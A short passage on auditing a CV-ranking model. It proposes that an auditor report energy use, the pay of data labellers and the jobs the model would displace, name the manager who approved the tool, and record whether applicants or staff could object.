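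The organisation that uses a system has to decide whether it is worth having, whatever the law requires. For the CV-ranking model, an auditor could report the electricity used for every 1,000 applications, the pay of the people who labelled the data and the number of recruiters the employer expects to replace. The report could also name the manager who decided the tool was worth using given these figures, and record whether applicants or staff had a chance to object.
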